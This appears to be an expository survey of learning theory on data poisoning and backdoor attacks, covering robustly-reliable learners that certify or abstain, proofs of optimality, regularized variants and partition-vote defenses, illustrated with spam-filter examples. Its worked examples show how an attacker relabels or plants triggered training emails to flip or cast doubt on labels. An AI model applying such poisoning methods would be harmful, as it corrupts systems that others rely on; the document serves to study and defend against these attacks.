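*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) defines a *robustly-reliable learner*, which returns a label and a poison share $\eta$ for each new input. The label must be correct whenever the true classifier belongs to the hypothesis class and the attacker has changed at most a share $\eta$ of the training examples. This must hold even if the attacker knew the input in advance and aimed every change at it. If the learner cannot give this guarantee for any $\eta$, it abstains, returning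 no label.

To certify a label at level $\eta$, the learner considers every classifier in the class that mislabels at most a fraction $\eta$ of the training set. If all these classifiers give the new input the same label, the learner returns that label. The true classifier makes no errors on clean data, so it can be wrong only on the examples the attacker changed. If the attacker changed at most a fraction $\eta$ of the training set, the true classifier is one of those considered, so the label they agree on is correct.

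The learner does not have to list all these classifiers, because it can use ERM to find the best one that labels the new email "spam" and the best one that labels it "not spam". To force a label, it adds copies of the new email with that label to the training set, one more than the number of training emails, so that getting the copies wrong is worse than getting every training email wrong. Suppose that, out of 1,000 training emails, the best classifier for "spam" gets 3 wrong and the best for "not spam" gets 41 wrong. If the attacker changed at most 40 emails, the true label must be "spam", so the learner certifies it at 4%. If the two counts are equal, it abstains. The owner has to train twice for every new email, which is impractical for a large model.

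### Why no learner can certify more

Balcan and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal. Suppose some classifier $h'$ gives the new input a different label from the true classifier $h^*$, and the two disagree on at most a fraction $2\eta$ of the clean training examples. The attacker can relabel half of the examples they disagree on to match $h'$. The resulting training set could have come from either classifier, with at most a fraction $\eta$ of the examples changed. Any label the learner returns would be wrong for one of the two classifiers, so the learner has to abstain.

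In the link-counting example, suppose that emails with five or more links are spam and that the training set has 100 emails for each number of links from 0 to 9. An attacker who can change 5% of the set relabels 50 of the emails with five links. The rules "five or more" and "six or more" then make 50 errors each, so the learner abstains on emails with five links. The attacker could do the same to emails with four links. To cast doubt on emails with three links, the attacker would have to make "three or more" fit as well as the true rule. Those two rules disagree on 200 emails, so the attacker would have to relabel 100, twice the number allowed. The learner therefore certifies the other 80% of the mail whatever the attacker does.

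The guarantee is similar for linear classifiers through the origin when the inputs are spread evenly over a ball in $d$ dimensions. The share of inputs that the learner cannot certify is at most

$$\pi\sqrt d\,(2\eta+\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the training set grows. With nine features, 1% poison and $\varepsilon=0.1\%$, the learner certifies just over 80% of inputs. Reaching that $\varepsilon$ takes about 14 million examples with $\delta=0.01$ and all constants set to 1. From about 230 features the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

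Finding the best linear classifier on poisoned data is intractable in general. Balcan and colleagues give a polynomial-time learner that avoids this step for a broad family of distributions that includes the Gaussian. It assumes that the examples the attacker may replace are chosen at random. The share of inputs it cannot certify grows as $\sqrt d\,\eta$, up to logarithmic factors.

### What the learner does with triggered inputs

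If the class can memorize a triggered set, then by the definition of memorization capacity it contains two classifiers that fit any clean training set, however large, but disagree on every triggered input. This learner must therefore abstain on all triggered inputs, even at $\eta=0$.

A learner trained on poisoned data still abstains where clean data cannot settle the label, provided it allows for enough poison. Suppose an attacker adds 20 marked spam emails labelled "not spam", and every classifier in the class treats all marked spam alike. A backdoored classifier makes no errors on the training data, while the true classifier makes 20. If the owner allows for 20 or more poisoned emails, the learner has to consider both classifiers, so it abstains on marked spam. If the owner allows for only 19, the learner rules out the true classifier and certifies "not spam". That certificate gives no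 guarantee, because it assumes at most 19 poisoned emails and the data contains 20.

The guarantee holds even when new inputs do not come from the clean distribution. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reliable learning in challenging environments* that a prediction known to be correct stays correct when an attacker has altered the input. A certified label is the true label of the altered input, which is also the true label of the original because a trigger does not change it.

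Abstaining also stops attacks that memorization capacity does not account for. In the earlier counterexample, the capacity is zero, but for every finite clean set, some classifier fits all the data and mislabels the point 2. The true classifier also fits the clean data, so the two classifiers disagree at 2 and the learner abstains.

The learner also refuses harmless inputs if they are unusual. In the linear spam filter with 30,000 unused words, classifiers that fit the clean data can give different labels to any email containing one of those words. The learner therefore refuses every such email, even if the new word is the surname of a new colleague. In the case with three features, it certifies only inputs whose second and third features are both zero, so it refuses $(5,\,0.001,\,0)$ as well as the triggered input $(1,1,0)$.

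### The cost of refusing

*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) measures this penalty for a learner that sees $T$ inputs one at a time. Most come from a fixed distribution, but an attacker may inject others. After each input, the learner predicts or abstains, and then sees the true label. It incurs a penalty for every wrong prediction and for abstaining on an ordinary input, but not for abstaining on an injected one.

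If the learner knows the distribution, earlier work gives a total error of order $d^2\log T$ over $T$ inputs for a class of VC dimension $d$. Edelman and Goel prove that without this knowledge, the error can be of order $\sqrt T$ even when $d=1$. For $d=1$, a million inputs and constants set to 1, these formulas give about 14 when the distribution is known and 1,000 when it is not.

The proof divides the stream into about $\sqrt T$ blocks. Only one block, chosen at random, contains ordinary inputs, and the attacker fills the others with inputs that look just as ordinary, so any abstention has about a $1/\sqrt T$ chance of falling on an ordinary input. Each block also has one special input with the opposite label, which turns up about once in $\sqrt T$ draws, so a prediction has a similar chance of being wrong. Whether the learner abstains or predicts, it makes about $\sqrt T$ mistakes on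 average over $T$ inputs, counting each abstention on an ordinary input as a mistake. This attacker never falsifies a label, so an attacker who can also do that is at least as hard to handle.

### Limiting the complexity of the true classifier

With a very flexible class, the learner refuses to predict on almost every input. If the class contains every possible classifier, then for any new input, some classifier fits the training data but gives that input the wrong label, so the learner can't certify a label for any input outside the training set. Large neural networks are probably close to this case, since they can fit even random labels.

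Blum and Saless (2025), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, solve this problem by also assuming that the true classifier is simple. The owner chooses a measure of complexity and a budget $b$, the largest number of poisoned examples to allow for. For each new input, the learner returns a label $y$ and two complexity levels, $c_{\text{low}}$ and $c_{\text{high}}$, such that:

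- some classifier of complexity $c_{\text{low}}$ makes at most $b$ training errors and gives the input the label $y$
- no classifier of complexity below $c_{\text{high}}$ makes at most $b$ training errors and gives it another label.

The label $y$ is then correct if the training set has at most $b$ poisoned examples and the true classifier's complexity is below $c_{\text{high}}$. The learner abstains if $c_{\text{high}}$ is no larger than $c_{\text{low}}$.

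One of their measures, for inputs that are single numbers, counts how often the label switches as the number increases. Suppose a spam filter looks only at an email's number of links, and its class contains every possible classifier. The clean training set has one email for each number of links from 1 to 10, and those with six or more are spam. An attacker adds links to two spam emails until they have 20 and 22, and labels both "not spam". A new spam email then arrives with 21 links.

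| Budget $b$ | Fewest switches for "spam" | Fewest switches for "not spam" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | "not spam", if the true classifier has fewer than 4 switches |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | abstain |
| 2 to 4 | 1 | 2 | "spam", if the true classifier has fewer than 2 switches |
| 5 or 6 | 1 | 0 | "not spam", if the true classifier has no switches |
| 7 or more | 0 | 0 | abstain |

The true classifier has one switch and two emails are poisoned, so both assumptions hold in the third row and the answer is right. The assumption about poison is false with a budget of 0, and the assumption about complexity is false with a budget of 5 or 6.

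The extra certified predictions depend on an assumption that the data cannot confirm. Here the backdoored filter switches labels twice as the number of links grows, from "not spam" to "spam" and then back to "not spam" at about twenty links. An owner who thinks the true rule might also switch twice cannot rule this filter out and has to treat the email as uncertified. The method therefore defeats a backdoor only if the owner knows that the true classifier is simpler than any backdoored one that fits the data. A limit on the norm of a linear classifier works similarly, by excluding classifiers that put a large weight on the trigger.

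Blum and Saless prove that no learner of this kind can certify more inputs from the same training set. For a true classifier with $c$ switches, they also show that the learner certifies at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of clean inputs, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of clean examples is at least

$$\frac{2c}{\varepsilon}\Big(2(b+1)+8\ln\frac{2c}{\delta}\Big).$$

With three switches, a budget of 10, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, this is about 8,800 examples. The proof places a narrow interval on each side of every true switch. With this much data, each interval very likely contains at least $b+1$ clean examples. A classifier with at most $b$ errors correctly labels at least one example in every interval, so it must also switch near each true switch. That uses up all $c$ switches, so it agrees with the true classifier outside these intervals.

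A classifier with no more switches than the true classifier cannot fit a backdoor, so the proof also covers triggered inputs, unless they fall inside one of the narrow intervals. If the owner allows even one extra switch, the guarantee can fail for a trigger beyond the range of the clean data.

In this model the attacker can add examples but cannot change or remove clean ones. Added examples can only rule out more classifiers, so the attacker cannot make the learner refuse more inputs than it would on the clean data with the same budget.

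For the switch count, the learner prepares tables once and then processes each new input in time proportional to $b$, without retraining. A second measure is the inverse of the distance from the new input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. The learner can calculate it from the distances to the training examples, for any number of classes. A third measure is based on the smallest such distance over the new input and the clean training examples. The learner can compute it efficiently for two classes, but the problem is NP-hard for three or more. Blum and Saless acknowledge that such guarantees can require a great deal of computation in general.

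### Learning under attacks on a single test input

A learner that always predicts can also withstand attacks aimed at one input, if it only has to be right on most clean inputs. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) considers an attacker who sees the test input and then replaces up to $b$ of the $m$ training examples. The paper proves that if $b/m$ falls to zero as $m$ grows, every class that is learnable without an attack remains learnable.

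Their learner divides the training set into about $\sqrt{bm}$ parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. With a million examples and 100 replacements, this gives 10,000 parts of 100 examples each. The attacker can alter at most 100 parts, and so at most 1% of the votes. The full proof assigns examples to parts at random, so the attacker gains nothing by reordering them.

The vote also certifies that its prediction is stable. If 9,000 of the 10,000 classifiers agree, an attacker who replaces fewer than 4,000 examples cannot change the outcome. This does not guarantee that the prediction is correct, since a filter that labels every email as spam is perfectly stable and often wrong. A robustly-reliable learner does certify that its label is correct.

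The result does not extend to a constant share of poison. Gao and colleagues construct a task for linear classifiers with three features in which an attacker who relabels any fixed share of the data, however small, can cause almost every test input to be misclassified. This applies to any learner whose error without an attack falls to zero as the data grow. A learner that accepts some error on clean data can do better. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives a learner for the case where the class contains a perfect classifier. Its error is of order $d\eta$, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $\eta$ is the share of poison, and the paper proves that this is the best possible. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that without a perfect classifier, the best possible increase in error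 is about $\sqrt{d\eta}$, and only a randomized learner can achieve it. For $d=10$ and 0.1% poison, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the error is 1% in the first case and the increase in error is 10% in the second.

A backdoor attack with a fixed number of poisoned examples stays within the poisoning budget of Gao and colleagues, because the poisoned share of the training data falls toward zero as the clean set grows. But their guarantee covers the average error on clean test inputs, and a backdoor does not raise that error if none of those inputs contains the trigger.

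The stability certificate applies to a triggered input because it depends only on the votes for that input. With 100 poisoned emails and 10,000 parts, at least 9,900 classifiers were trained on data without the mark. If nearly all of them classify a marked email as spam, the poison cannot change the result. But their training data doesn't determine how they respond to the mark, so nearly all of them could be wrong and the certificate would be just as strong.
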